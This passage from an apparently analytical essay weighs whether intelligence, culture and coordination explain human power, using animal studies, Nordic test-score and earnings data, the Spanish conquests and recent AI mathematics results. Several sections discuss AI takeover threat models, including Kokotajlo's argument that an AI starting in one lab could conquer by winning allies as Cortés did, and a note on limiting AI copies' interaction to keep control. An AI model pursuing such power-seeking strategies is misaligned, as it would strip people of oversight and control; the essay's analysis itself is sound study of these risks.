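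Comparing different minds within the same culture gives the opposite result. A chimpanzee that grows up in a modern household has access to the same books, tools and teachers as the children there, and it gets almost nothing from them. Together, the two comparisons suggest that a mind needs a certain level of ability to join a cumulative culture, and that among those who have joined, differences in what they inherit from it can easily outweigh differences in talent. Neither comparison shows what would happen with a mind as far above humans as humans are above chimpanzees.

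### How far the two accounts agree

The two accounts conflict less than their names suggest. Pinker makes shared knowledge one of the main rewards of intelligence. Richerson and Boyd, who emphasize culture, treat individual and social learning as complements. Copying successful people works well once there are several versions of an idea to compare, but when a good idea is new and rare, there is hardly anything to copy and people have to rely on individual learning. Species with larger brains also tend to do more of both kinds of learning. Richerson and Boyd describe human technology as the product of fairly weak individual intelligence applied by a whole population over many generations, with results no single genius could match.

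The remaining disagreement is about how much each factor contributes and how people come by their techniques. If the cognitive account is right, some people should understand why a technique works and pass that understanding on, whereas under the cultural account, techniques should often work better than anyone can explain. Manioc processing and the Fijian taboos fit the cultural account, while the vine in the armadillo burrow fits the cognitive one. Real societies have plenty of both kinds of technique, so neither account is likely to explain them all.

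"Intelligence" in the explanation premise therefore can't mean the power of one mind. "Coordination" also has to include cooperation between generations, since a hunter in 1800 relied on knowledge from people who had died centuries earlier. With those changes the premise holds up well, but it no longer supports the short argument that humans rule because each of them is clever, so anything cleverer than a human would rule too.

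Recent research has turned to how the two kinds of ability shaped each other. *The coevolution of cognition and sociality* (Hahn, Sergiou and colleagues, 2025) describes a feedback loop in animals generally. Group life makes new demands on cognition, but it can also reduce uncertainty and so lessen the need for cognition. Animals' choices about whom to associate with in turn shape the group.

Taylor-Davies (2026), in *Representational capacity shapes both the "whether" and "how" of social learning*, simulated one part of this loop. Agents had to learn which mushrooms were edible from features such as colour and spots, with a limit on how many features they could take in at once. Social learning spread or died out depending on how well it helped them survive. It spread most strongly among agents of intermediate ability. The least able agents did badly alone, but they had little to learn from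 neighbours who were just as limited. The most able agents had well-informed neighbours but didn't need them much. In simple environments, low-ability agents who adjusted their beliefs to match their neighbours' cues did worse than those who ignored everyone.

This supports the idea that culture needs capable minds before it can start, and may help explain why so few species have much of it. It also raises a puzzle, because humans are both the most capable species and the one that relies most on learning from others. Taylor-Davies suggests that the value of learning from others depends on ability relative to the difficulty of the environment. In this view, as human knowledge spread, it made the world too complicated for any one person to master, so people stayed in the range where learning from others is useful. The simulations don't test this suggestion, because they keep the difficulty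 of the environment fixed. They also cover the beginnings of social learning more than the long accumulation of culture that followed.

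## Whether greater intelligence has brought power among species, people and societies

Humanity's rise is a single case, and human intelligence developed alongside language, tools and inherited knowledge, so it is hard to tell how much intelligence contributed on its own. Looking at other cases can help. If intelligence tends to bring power, cleverer animals should usually dominate less clever ones, cleverer people should tend to end up in charge, and a small group that out-thinks its opponents should sometimes beat a much larger one.

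Grace considers several such cases and doubts that intelligence is "an overwhelming advantage". Intelligence helps in gaining power and resources, but so do money, allies, social standing and evident trustworthiness. Grace knows of no reason to expect a lead in intelligence to eventually make up for a lack of the others.

### Other species

Carlsmith observes that chimpanzees never controlled the fate of mice, and there are many similar examples. Grace points out that elephants don't rule gnats and don't obviously have more control over their environment than gnats do. This slightly understates elephants' control, since they can turn woodland into grassland by pushing over trees, though they can do so because of their weight rather than their intelligence. The comparison is also odd because elephants and gnats want different things and rarely get in each other's way.

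Chimpanzees and leopards are a better test because they come into direct conflict. According to *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, lions and leopards fairly often kill chimpanzees, and chimpanzees have done nothing to change the forest to their advantage. The author, who admits to not being an expert, knows of no general pattern in which the smartest animal in an area controls the ecosystem or wipes out less intelligent animals that threaten it.

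Biology suggests why greater intelligence might not consistently bring power among species. The human brain makes up about 2 percent of the body's mass but uses about 20 percent of its resting energy. Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, cites this figure alongside two studies with contrasting results. In 2007 Sol and colleagues found that birds with relatively large brains die less often in the wild. In 2016 Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues found that large-brained mammals are at greater risk of extinction because they have long pregnancies, wean their young late and bear small litters. A bigger brain can therefore help an individual animal survive while making its species more likely to go extinct.

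A reader's comment on the chimpanzee essay adds a reason from game theory why the smarter side may not win. People who expect it to win often have chess in mind, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Many real conflicts are more like the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and each hopes the other will swerve. A driver who has visibly thrown away the steering wheel beats a clever opponent, because the opponent can work out that swerving is now the best move. A cleverer driver might have thrown the wheel away first, but when both sides stand to lose badly from a fight, a stubborn side can sometimes beat a much more intelligent one.

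Defenders of the species comparison can appeal to Russell's idea of a threshold and put elephants and leopards below it, along with chimpanzees. This fits every case, which is part of the problem. With only one species above the threshold, nobody can say where it is or even what it measures. Commenters on the essay propose the ability to make weapons better than other animals' claws and teeth, to build shelters and store food, or to accumulate knowledge over generations. All of these depend on what people make and pass on, as well as on how well each person thinks.

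If a mental threshold exists, crossing it seems to have started a very slow process. By Klotz's dates, *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years and took up farming only in the last 10,000. An AI that crossed a similar threshold might go through the process much faster, but we can't estimate how fast from the human case.

### Whether lasting a long time is the right test

Klotz's main objection is more radical and concerns how people measure success. He accepts that humans dominate the planet and that general intelligence gives them extraordinary power to do things. But he argues that the reasoning is circular, because people judge success by technology and control of the environment, which intelligence produces, and then conclude that intelligence is the key to success. He proposes measuring success instead by how long a lineage lasts, because this favours no particular trait.

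Humans do badly when species are compared by how long they have existed. Horseshoe crabs have existed for over 450 million years, about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*, and cyanobacteria for around three billion. Mass extinctions don't seem to have favoured clever animals either. The asteroid impact 66 million years ago led to the extinction of about 76 percent of species, and the survivors tended to be small, to eat many kinds of food, and to live in burrows or water. Palaeontologists don't list brain size among the traits that helped. Mammals' brains grew larger afterwards, when the survivors spread into niches the dinosaurs left empty.

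The comparison is uneven because "horseshoe crabs" covers several genera and "cyanobacteria" a vast group of organisms, while *Homo sapiens* is one young species. Horseshoe crabs have existed 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*, but less than ten times as long as primates, which have been around for more than 50 million years. The extinction evidence is also limited, since no animal alive at the time had anything like human intelligence. Klotz concedes that a more advanced intelligence might cope better with an asteroid, but calls this speculation because it has never happened.

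A bigger problem is that persistence doesn't measure power. The argument from human success starts from large, intended effects on the world, and horseshoe crabs have lasted 450 million years with hardly any such effects. Nor is it part of the argument that humanity's effects are good for humanity. Klotz claims that general intelligence is the only survival strategy that endangers the species that has it, through nuclear weapons and engineered diseases, for example. If so, that is evidence of power. But it complicates the requirement that the effects be intended, because a species that wrecks its own climate has had an enormous effect that it did not want.

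The objection is more useful as a warning about the time span. Humanity's large effects are recent, and nobody knows whether a species can have them for long. Human success therefore gives some support to the claim that a superintelligent AI could transform the world, but almost none to the claim that it could then keep control for millions of years.

### Test scores, pay and office

The best evidence about individual people comes from the Nordic countries, whose armed forces tested the intelligence of most young men for decades. Researchers can compare a man's score in his youth with what he earned, or the office he held, twenty years later. They report the results in standard deviations, a measure of spread; a man one standard deviation above the average outscores about 84 percent of the others.

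Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, compared the cognitive ability scores and wages of 59,000 Swedish men. Better-paid men scored higher on average, and the relationship was strong up to about €60,000 a year. Above that, average ability levelled off at about one standard deviation above the mean, and the top 1 percent of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them. The researchers had expected something like this because they theorised that family background and the tendency of success to lead to further success matter more than ability near the top. Similarly, according to Linköping University (2023), differences in prestige among accountants, doctors, lawyers, professors, judges and members of parliament were unrelated to differences in their cognitive ability.

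The economist Marko Terviö repeated the analysis for Finland. *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (Terviö, 2023) reports that the Finnish and Swedish curves are remarkably similar below the top tenth of earners, but that at the top the Finnish curve gets steeper while the Swedish one goes flat. Terviö could not explain this difference. Finnish men at the 80th percentile of earnings averaged about the 60th percentile on the test, those at the 90th about the 68th, and those in the top 1 percent about the 80th.

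Bernt Bratsberg, Ole Rogeberg and Terviö studied over 350,000 men in each of Norway and Finland and found similar results in both countries, as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024). The top 1 percent of earners scored one standard deviation higher on intelligence tests than men on middling pay, who scored about half a standard deviation higher than the bottom 1 percent. Some high scorers earned very little, but almost no very low scorers were among the top earners.

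The dispute matters because the argument from human success depends on extra ability continuing to bring further success. If the Swedish plateau were general, being brighter than most people would help a man rise, but being brighter still would not help him further. Two of the three countries show the opposite. Even on the steeper curves, though, top earners' scores are only moderately high, with about one man in five outscoring a typical top earner. None of these tests provides much evidence about exceptional minds, either. The Swedish army's nine-point scale, for example, gave the top 4 percent of men the same mark.

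Pay is a rough guide to power, and it can rise for reasons unrelated to talent. In *Since You're So Rich, You Must Be Really Smart*, Böhm, Metzger and Strömberg found that wages in Swedish finance surged even though workers' measured ability did not improve. People who run large organisations are a more direct test of whether intelligence brings power.

Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer (2018), in *Are CEOs born leaders?*, used Swedish military records on 1.3 million men, 26,000 of whom led a company at some point between 2004 and 2010. The records include cognitive ability, height and a psychologist's rating of traits such as emotional stability and willingness to take responsibility. The median head of a large company, one with at least $1.3 billion in assets, was in the top 17 percent for cognitive ability, and fewer than a fifth of these chief executives were in the top 5 percent. About 220,000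 men in the sample scored at least as well as the median head, and almost none of them ran a company that large. The psychologist's rating predicted who would become a chief executive better than the cognitive test did.

On all three traits combined, the median large-company chief did reach the top 5 percent. But for every such chief, more than a hundred men in other management jobs had a better combination and did not get the top post in those seven years. Together the traits explained only about a tenth of large-company chiefs' extra pay. Adams and colleagues conclude that the traits seem necessary for reaching the top but are not sufficient. Company founders, many of whom had an impressive record of building a business from nothing, scored 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations lower than the hired chiefs of non-family firms.

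The results for elected politicians are similar. *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) linked the military tests to records of everyone who stood for Sweden's parliament or a municipal council between 1982 and 2010, over 200,000 candidates. Average scores rose at every step from unsuccessful candidates to councillors, mayors and members of parliament. Mayors scored 0.68 standard deviations above the population average and members of parliament 0.84, which puts the average member ahead of about four men in five. Swedish mayors have real power, because municipalities spend about a quarter of the country's GDP and run its schools and elderly care.

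Dal Bó and colleagues compared the councillors with their brothers to check whether clever people do well in politics only because they come from privileged families. The councillors' lead over their brothers in cognitive scores was 70 percent as large as their lead over the general population, so most of the advantage was their own rather than their families'. This is good evidence that ability helps people win office, at least in Sweden. Other things clearly help too. Doctors had the highest cognitive scores of any group in the comparison, followed by economists and political scientists at universities, who had some of the lowest ratings for leadership.

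The richest men in Finland, the heads of Sweden's largest companies and the members of its parliament average near the 80th percentile for intelligence. Intelligence clearly helps people succeed, but it leaves most of their success unexplained. Grace reaches a similar conclusion from rougher figures, such as an estimate that people with an IQ of 130 earn about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. Grace also suspects that people who become very successful through their minds often do so more by displaying intelligence, as novelists and comedians do, than by using it to make decisions.

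Some of the unexplained part may come from what people want. Science Norway reports that Knüpfer and his colleagues suggest many of the smartest people may think the money isn't worth the pressure and uncertainty of running a company. In that case, the figures understate how much intelligence could help someone who set out to gain power, which is a closer comparison for what an AI *could* do.

### Whether people differ enough for the test to count

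The usual reply to this evidence is that all humans are nearly alike in intelligence. Height barely separates good professional basketball players from mediocre ones because everyone in the league is tall, but height still matters in basketball. Likewise, intelligence might have little effect on who becomes a mayor rather than a plumber, but still give a superintelligence an enormous advantage over humans.

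Grace replies that human performance varies a lot, and gives the example of chess, where the gap in ratings between the best and worst players seems to be of the same order as the gap between an amateur and someone who moves at random. But a chess rating reflects years of practice as well as general ability, so ratings can vary hugely even if intelligence varies little. The example does show that tiny differences between brains, plus training, can become large differences in what people can do. Even so, great chess players don't have much power.

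Another reason to distrust the human evidence, which Grace does not discuss, is that people can hire others who are more intelligent than they are. In the Swedish data, lawyers outscored both mayors and chief executives on the cognitive test, and mayors and chief executives hire lawyers. A leader needs enough judgement to choose advisers and follow their advice, but can hire people for any other intellectual ability they lack. This weakens the link between a person's own intelligence and their power. Leaders can do this because many people have similar ability, but if one mind were far better than all the others, nobody could hire its equal.

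The reply that people are too similar in intelligence to show how much it matters has some force, but it isn't evidence that greater intelligence brings power. If the reply is right, the careers of brilliant people can't support the argument from human success either.

### The conquests of Mexico and Peru

Within a country, laws stop clever people from simply taking what they want. Societies that had never met had no such protection from each other, and the Spanish conquests are the favourite example of what could happen. In a 2020 talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo uses them to argue against the view that an AI starting in one laboratory with few resources would need "god-like" intelligence or technology to overcome the rest of the world.

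Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, and the Aztec capital fell in 1521. Francisco Pizarro had 168 men when he seized the Inca emperor Atahualpa in 1532. Kokotajlo also cites Afonso de Albuquerque of Portugal, who captured a string of ports around the Indian Ocean between 1506 and 1513, usually with about a thousand European soldiers. Kokotajlo says he would have guessed from a list of the Spaniards' equipment alone that they could beat a force ten times their size, but they beat empires about 10,000 times their size.

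By Kokotajlo's own estimate, though, local allies made up 98 percent of Cortés's army, or 49 for every Spaniard. The ratio of 10,000 to one compares the Spaniards with everyone they ended up ruling, but the war was between the Aztecs and a large coalition that included a few hundred Spaniards.

Kokotajlo sees conquest as largely a diplomatic process of persuading people to obey. A would-be ruler has to make everyone expect that everyone else will support him. Each victory brings allies for the next battle, so Cortés never had to be stronger than all of Mexico at once.

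A reply in the discussion of the talk draws on the historian Matthew Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003) and gives the Spaniards' allies more of the credit. Mexico contained many mutually hostile peoples, who sought allies against one another, especially against the strongest. The Tlaxcalans, old enemies of the Aztecs, saw the Spaniards as useful reinforcements and kept a favoured status after the war. For years the Spaniards ruled through local elites and the existing tribute system, and in some regions they took the Aztecs' place at the top. Native rebellions in Mexico continued until 1933.

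### What gave the conquistadors their advantage

Writers disagree about how much each of the Spaniards' tools (steel, horses, guns and ships) mattered. Before studying the histories closely, Kokotajlo guessed in *predictions questions about conquistadors* that armour would prove the most important, followed by horses, steel weapons and guns, and gave this ranking a 20 percent chance of being right. An arquebus, an early gun, took about two minutes to reload, and the Spaniards mostly fought with swords.

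A questioner at the talk suggested that armour made the Spaniards practically invulnerable. Kokotajlo answered that many of them swapped it for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and nearly as good, and that the Aztecs killed plenty of Spaniards and nearly wiped them out several times. Horses probably deserve more weight than he gives them. Small groups of riders scattered much larger forces that had never faced cavalry, and Inca armies did better once they got used to horses.

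Restall's own explanation is mainly disease, divisions among native peoples, and steel weapons, above all the sword. Disease fits Kokotajlo's argument least well, because it wasn't a form of intelligence, coordination or tool use. The Spaniards didn't plan the epidemics or understand them. Smallpox struck the Aztec capital in 1520, during the war. In Peru, an epidemic seems to have killed the emperor before Pizarro arrived, and the struggle to succeed him became a civil war.

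Kokotajlo's critics argued that the epidemics made the conquests possible, leaving little for cunning or technology to explain. He replied that disease worked by weakening the empires, and could not have cut their strength by more than about 90 percent. The critics thought a society that loses 90 percent of its people loses nearly all its ability to act together, and so perhaps 99.9 percent of its strength.

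The Spaniards started out outnumbered 10,000 to one. If disease killed 90 percent of their enemies, they were still outnumbered 1,000 to one, and their victory remains astonishing. If it killed 99.9 percent, they were outnumbered ten to one, exactly the odds Kokotajlo would have guessed their equipment could overcome. But both figures are probably too high for the years of the conquest, because most of the deaths came over the following decades. The diseases also killed Spain's allies. Albuquerque's victories need another explanation, since the peoples around the Indian Ocean had lived with Old World diseases for centuries.

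Kokotajlo also considers the Europeans' experience important. The Spaniards had already conquered the Canary Islands and much of the Caribbean, Pizarro could copy Cortés, and the Portuguese had spent about a century building forts along the African coast. They had met unfamiliar peoples many times and had some idea what they could get away with. Atahualpa had no reason to expect that a few foreigners would invite him to a meeting in order to kidnap him.

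Japan in the 1850s also faced visitors with much better weapons, and the gap was perhaps wider than the one the Aztecs had faced. But Japan's leaders knew what European powers had done in China, and the country modernised and stayed independent.

Experience of this kind is accumulated knowledge. Pizarro was illiterate, and nobody in the debate suggests that Spaniards had better minds than Aztecs or Incas. The conquests therefore support the parts of the explanation premise that concern tools and coordination, including coordination with people who had their own reasons to help, but they provide very little evidence about intelligence. Using them as precedents for AI requires assuming that a more intelligent system could work out for itself what the conquistadors had learned from earlier expeditions. Franklin's men failed to work out what the Netsilik knew, which is a reason for some caution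 about that assumption.

The examples may also have been selected because they succeeded. When asked about conquistadors who failed, Kokotajlo estimated that perhaps six to twelve parties wandered around the Americas, found little and starved, and said that this nearly happened to Cortés and Pizarro too. But nobody could have failed against other empires as large as the ones those two conquered, because the Americas had none. Luck alone seems unlikely to explain three such conquests by neighbouring kingdoms within about thirty years, although they weren't independent trials, because Pizarro was following Cortés's example.

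### How small advantages grow

Another participant in the discussion suggested how a modest advantage could have such a large result. The richest people in the world are cleverer, harder-working or luckier than the average person by enough to stay on top of an enterprise that can grow to the size of the world economy, but not by a factor of a million. If each conquest supplies soldiers and money for the next, an empire's final size may depend more on how much there is to conquer than on how big its original advantage was. This would also explain the Nordic figures, in which small differences in ability accompany very large differences in pay.

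One objection is that nobody has ever conquered the world. Kokotajlo answered that nobody has ever owned all the money either, although having money makes it easier to get more. A growing empire also has to deal with slow communication, more languages, and less loyalty as the common enemy becomes weaker and more distant. A third participant, the AI researcher John Wentworth, had noticed that large premodern empires seemed to stop growing at around 60 million people, give or take a factor of two. By his count, only the Mongols got far beyond that by conquest, reaching about 110 million, and within a generation their empire had split in a war over the succession.

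## Whether AI can inherit human knowledge and add to it

Pizarro could not read, but he could draw on his predecessors' experience, and the Netsilik could draw on centuries of other people's trial and error. If inherited knowledge is the main source of human power, the scale premise requires a superintelligent AI to learn what people already know and add to it, as well as think well. Some critics of the species comparison add that even an AI that did both might gain much less than humans did, because the largest gains from sharing knowledge may come only once.

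### A step that may happen only once

In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, Vinding (2020) objects that humans differ from chimpanzees in a way that no AI could differ from humans. Chimpanzees have no symbolic language and no technology that improves from one generation to the next, while humans have a great deal of both. Vinding calls these zero-to-one differences. Once a species has language and cumulative technology, it can expand them but can't acquire them again.

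Astronomers already predict the motions of the planets so accurately that a better mind could improve the predictions only slightly. Biologists once had no idea of natural selection and now have a detailed account of life's history, and nobody can make that discovery again. Humans once used only the energy they digested and now use hundreds of quintillions of joules a year. Vinding regards any further increase as merely quantitative.

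Vinding quotes two other writers in support. The economist Robin Hanson disputed the idea that future machines will be as incomprehensible to people as people are to goldfish. He replied that goldfish fail to understand us because they seem incapable of any abstract thought, whereas people can think abstractly and already have several sciences of mind. The technology writer Ramez Naam pointed out that even for a Matrioshka brain, a hypothetical computer the size of a solar system, people can already calculate how much computing it could do and know that signals between two such brains could not travel faster than light.

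The argument from human success is about effects, which Hanson's and Naam's points about understanding don't address. A general may understand the opposing army and still lose to it. A quantitative change can also be large. If an AI-run economy used ten times as much energy as humanity does now, the increase would be nine times as large as the entire rise in energy use from campfires to power stations.

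The number of zero-to-one steps also depends on how finely one divides history. Germ theory, electric power and computing all went from nothing to something long after people had language. If these count as new steps, there may be more to take. If they only expanded an old step, then expansion accounts for most of the difference in power between medieval and modern people, and an AI could do a great deal by expanding it further.

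The objection is stronger against the narrower inference that, because a modest change in brains opened a huge gap between apes and humans, another would open an equally huge gap between humans and AI. Vinding points out that most of the first gap lies between early humans and modern ones, and that it opened through a cultural process that took thousands of years.

*How Smart Are Humans?*, a post on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, makes a related argument that its author labels "free speculation". It supposes that only humans have an innate capacity for complex language, and that they are otherwise perhaps one and a half times as intelligent as other primates. The author thinks this would fit what we observe, because language alone would let a moderately clever species build up knowledge over generations. The author would not be surprised if orangutans with language eventually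 outcompeted humans without it. If the supposition is right, humans reaching space when apes have not is poor evidence about how far intelligence can vary, and we should perhaps expect "AI geniuses, but not AI gods".

This hypothesis is hard to test because language and intelligence nearly always come together. The post discusses Genie, a girl who spent her first 13 years in isolation and never developed a first language. Some researchers put her mental age at 14 between five and eight, but she had also suffered severe abuse, which alone could explain the result. A commenter asks whether a monkey with a perfect ability to communicate could learn calculus, but doubts that the question makes sense, since brains may have no clear boundary between communicating and thinking.

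Another argument for a smaller gap is that the first very capable AIs will arrive among billions of people who already speak, write and work together. Humans' lead over apes grew with human knowledge because apes got no share of it. But humans already have whatever an AI learns from the human record, so inheriting that knowledge only brings the AI level with humanity by itself. That seems right for humanity as a whole, but no one person knows more than a small fraction of the record, while one model can draw on most of published science at once.

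### Copying a trained mind

The main reply to the zero-to-one objection is that culture did make the difference, and that this favours AI. A commenter on *How Smart Are Humans?* points out that training a student to the level of an exceptional expert is notoriously hard, because language carries only part of what the expert knows and the student has to rebuild the rest. A trained AI is a file, and copying the file reproduces everything the original has learned. If humans became powerful by passing on knowledge, AIs no cleverer than humans could pass it on far better.

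The commenter adds an evolutionary reason to think human language is a fairly primitive tool. Humans would have taken over the world earlier if doing so had required less ability, so they probably had only just enough when they did. People with modern brains took hundreds of thousands of years to begin farming, which fits this argument. But the argument doesn't show how much more a stronger form of language could achieve.

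In Henrich's model of Tasmania, α is the loss in copying a skill and β is the variation between copies. Duplicating a file sets both to zero. A skill copied this way never decays, however small the group, so an epidemic could not make people forget how to build kayaks. But the skill never improves either, because all improvement in the model comes from the few copies that turn out better than the original. AIs could therefore keep knowledge by copying it perfectly, but they would still need some way of adding to it.

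Two copies of a model that have worked on different problems can't easily merge what they have learned. The commenter expects merging to be far easier for AIs than for people, but concedes that it may not happen automatically. Developers usually keep a model's internal settings fixed while people use it, so one copy's discovery reaches the others through notes, papers or a later round of training, much as it would among people.

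The post's author accepts most of the reply. AIs no cleverer than human geniuses could still benefit from copying and higher speed, and the author thinks that in every plausible scenario, unchecked AIs would end up with most of the power on Earth. "Geniuses, but not gods" therefore doesn't count against the conclusion of the argument from human success. The distinction matters to the author because it affects how people might keep control. If an AI's advantage came mainly from numbers and shared knowledge, people could stop the copies from interacting freely and still get useful work from each one.

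### What training on text passes on

Most of what a language model can pass on comes from human writing. A model begins as a network of billions of random numbers, called weights. Developers feed it text in short pieces called tokens, usually words or parts of words. At each point in the text, the network gives a probability to every token that might come next. A training program then adjusts all the weights slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable, and repeats this over trillions of tokens.

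The network learns facts and skills because they improve its predictions, and nobody tells it which ones to learn. Knowing the capital of Fiji helps it predict the next word after "the capital of Fiji is", and being able to do a long calculation helps it predict the next line of one. With enough text, the same training procedure teaches it grammar, chemistry, legal reasoning and the habits of good programmers. Training takes months, whereas a person needs about twenty years of education to reach the limits of what is known in one field.

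Two more stages usually follow. In the first, people or other models show the network examples of good answers or rate the answers it gives. In the second, the network attempts problems whose solutions a program can check, and training strengthens whatever led to the successful attempts. This stage is closer to practice than to inheritance. The network can find a method that was in none of its training texts and retain it in its updated weights.

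Training on text leaves out whatever people didn't write down. Scientists publish experiments that worked and rarely those that failed. Tradespeople seldom explain what everyone in the trade already knows. The text also contains errors, superstitions and lies, and learning to predict it does not by itself identify them as false. A model trained on this record can miss a crucial step, as Burke's party did when preparing nardoo.

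### Tacit knowledge

*Tacit knowledge* is knowledge that people have but don't or can't put into words. The standard example from science is a 1974 study by the sociologist Harry Collins, who interviewed physicists at British laboratories trying to build a TEA laser, a new design that used carbon dioxide gas at ordinary atmospheric pressure. Collins found no laboratory that had got the laser to work from the available written descriptions alone. Everyone who succeeded had been in personal contact with people who had a working one. Contact with a go-between who had never built the laser was not enough, and even contact with a successful builder was sometimes not enough.

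One crucial detail was the length of an electrical lead, because the laser would not work if the lead was too long. Some people had built working lasers with short leads without realising that the length mattered, so they could not have mentioned it in a paper.

A system that had read every paper on the TEA laser in 1974 would probably have got stuck where those laboratories did. But once someone had noticed that the length of the lead mattered, they could explain it in one sentence. Much tacit knowledge is like this, and people gradually write it down. Other skills, such as judging by touch how hard to pull a surgical thread, are much harder to describe. An AI could ask the people who have them, watch recordings of their work or learn by trial and error, though trial and error often requires physical experiments.

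Unwritten knowledge may also matter in ordinary office work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. None met Epoch's standard for its employees, although two led its general index of capabilities. An organisation's sense of what counts as finished work is partly tacit, which could be one of several reasons the models fell short.

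### Models as cultural technologies

Some researchers think large models only inherit human knowledge. In a 2025 article in *Science*, the political scientist Henry Farrell, the psychologist Alison Gopnik, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans argued that people should stop thinking of large models as intelligent agents and compare them instead with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies. These are "cultural and social technologies" that let people use information others have gathered. Gopnik had earlier contrasted this kind of transmission with the way children explore, test their guesses against the world and find out something new. In this view, a model is like a library that can answer questions, and it would not be expected to make discoveries.

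Even if this is right, AI could have large effects. Printing helped to transform Europe, though presses only reproduced what people had written. But a technology of this sort would extend human power while people still made the discoveries, so it would not satisfy the scale premise, which requires the AI itself to have the aptitudes.

The description fits the first stage of training very well. It fits much less well in the stage where a model tries out solutions and keeps what works, because the model is then learning from something other than human text. If the view is right, new knowledge should also keep coming from people, and anyone can check whether it does.

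### Open problems in mathematics

New mathematical knowledge no longer comes only from people. By July 2026, according to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, AI systems had made significant contributions to research mathematics on their own. On October 6, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the papers fully solve 63 percent of these problems and settle special cases of another 27 percent. About 42 percent come with a complete proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI withdrew three proofs and repaired fourteen. OpenAI's model typically used about three hours of ordinary computing per result.

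djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, judges that the best AI systems have recently become superhuman at solving open problems. In the middle of 2025 the headline news was that systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. By December 2026 AI systems, or people with heavy help from them, had solved dozens of open problems within a few months. The Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous of all, fell on November 20 to Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee who worked with the company's internal Claude models.

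The October release gives little support to the idea that AI finds only counterexamples, which a fast machine could reach by searching through many cases. Leech and colleagues describe most of the 372 results as general proofs and count only 78, or 21 percent, as counterexamples.

A defender of the cultural technology view could answer, with some truth, that the models only recombine what people taught them. One of the October papers proved that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros in a region where nobody had been able to rule them out. Leech and colleagues note that the paper proves a new sieve result but presents its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer recognised his favourite trick, replacing a geometric object with one from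 a different branch of mathematics, in the solutions to two problems that he thought could not be further apart. He called the solutions "deeply creative" and said he was stunned.

Human inventors also work mostly by combining what they inherit. Neither of Sauer's two problems had been solved before the model applied his trick to them. Most mathematicians make their discoveries by combining known methods to prove new theorems, so the model's proofs should count as discoveries too. The claim that large models transmit knowledge but cannot discover it is therefore false for mathematics, though it may have been true of the models of a few years ago.

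There are also early signs of AI work building on other AI work, as cumulative culture requires. Four other papers in the October release cite the one on the zeta function. Another paper, on whether an algorithm can decide which equations have solutions in fractions, depends on two other new results from the same release.

Humans still contributed a good deal. It can be hard to say whose idea a proof was, and Epoch AI left one solution off its list of problems solved by AI because an author thought it practically impossible to draw a sharp line between the human and the AI reasoning. Humans also chose nearly all of the questions. OpenAI's model solved or made progress on about 9 percent of the roughly 4,000 problems the company gave it, and mathematicians had spent decades deciding that those problems were worth solving. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) compares good open problems to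 drinking water on an island surrounded by seawater. Anyone can invent endless new problems, such as finding some very distant digit of pi, but few of them would teach anybody anything. Tao thinks mathematicians are now using up the good ones like a non-renewable resource. If that continues, further progress will depend on whether AI systems can find good questions themselves.

### Judging what is worth trying

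Researchers call the ability to choose good questions and promising approaches *research taste*. It is a large part of what a doctoral student learns from a supervisor, and much of it is tacit. Tests of whether AI has this ability have given mixed results so far.

For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had experienced AI safety researchers score research proposals written by a Claude model. The researchers scored them alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept the 92 pairs of proposals where the researchers felt confident and the scores differed by at least two points out of five. They estimate that other researchers would agree on the better proposal 77 percent of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60 percent of the time, and almost all the models scored within the range that guessing could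 produce. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leaders on general tests of AI agents.

With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points, so the test provides little evidence of how the models rank. Fable 5 did better, at 69 percent, on the 74 pairs in which the proposals addressed different questions. When both proposals addressed the same question, models seemed to give too much weight to how neatly each one answered it.

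*IdeaTaste* (2026) finds a similar result on a much larger scale, comparing over 90,000 AI proposals with the work of human researchers in four areas, including code generation and automated research. The AI systems were fairly good at finding the directions that a field was working on, but worse at turning them into the concrete approaches that researchers went on to pursue. Experts who did not know which proposals came from AI rated the AI proposals closest to human papers on presentation and furthest behind on expected success. Proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper did worst, which suggests that these ideas were weak rather than good ones that people had overlooked.

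*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) found the opposite when it tested how well models design experiments. In each of eight tasks in AI development, the model could only describe an experiment and interpret the result, while a separate AI wrote and ran the code. At least two human experts did each task under the same conditions, and the best human attempt set the standard. The strongest model, Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard; on average, it needed less than half the computing time to reach an equal score. The uncertainty is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37 times, but even the low end is above the human standard. The model also cost about a thirtieth as much.

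The tests differ in how quickly the researcher finds out whether an idea was good. Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks with quick feedback, so a model could try something, see the score and adjust. In TASTE, a model has to judge a proposal that nobody has carried out. AI agents also succeeded with good feedback in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen Yueh-Han, Wen and Kirchner. The agents devised training methods that significantly reduced ten faults in models, such as deception and flattery. Public benchmarks could already measure these faults.

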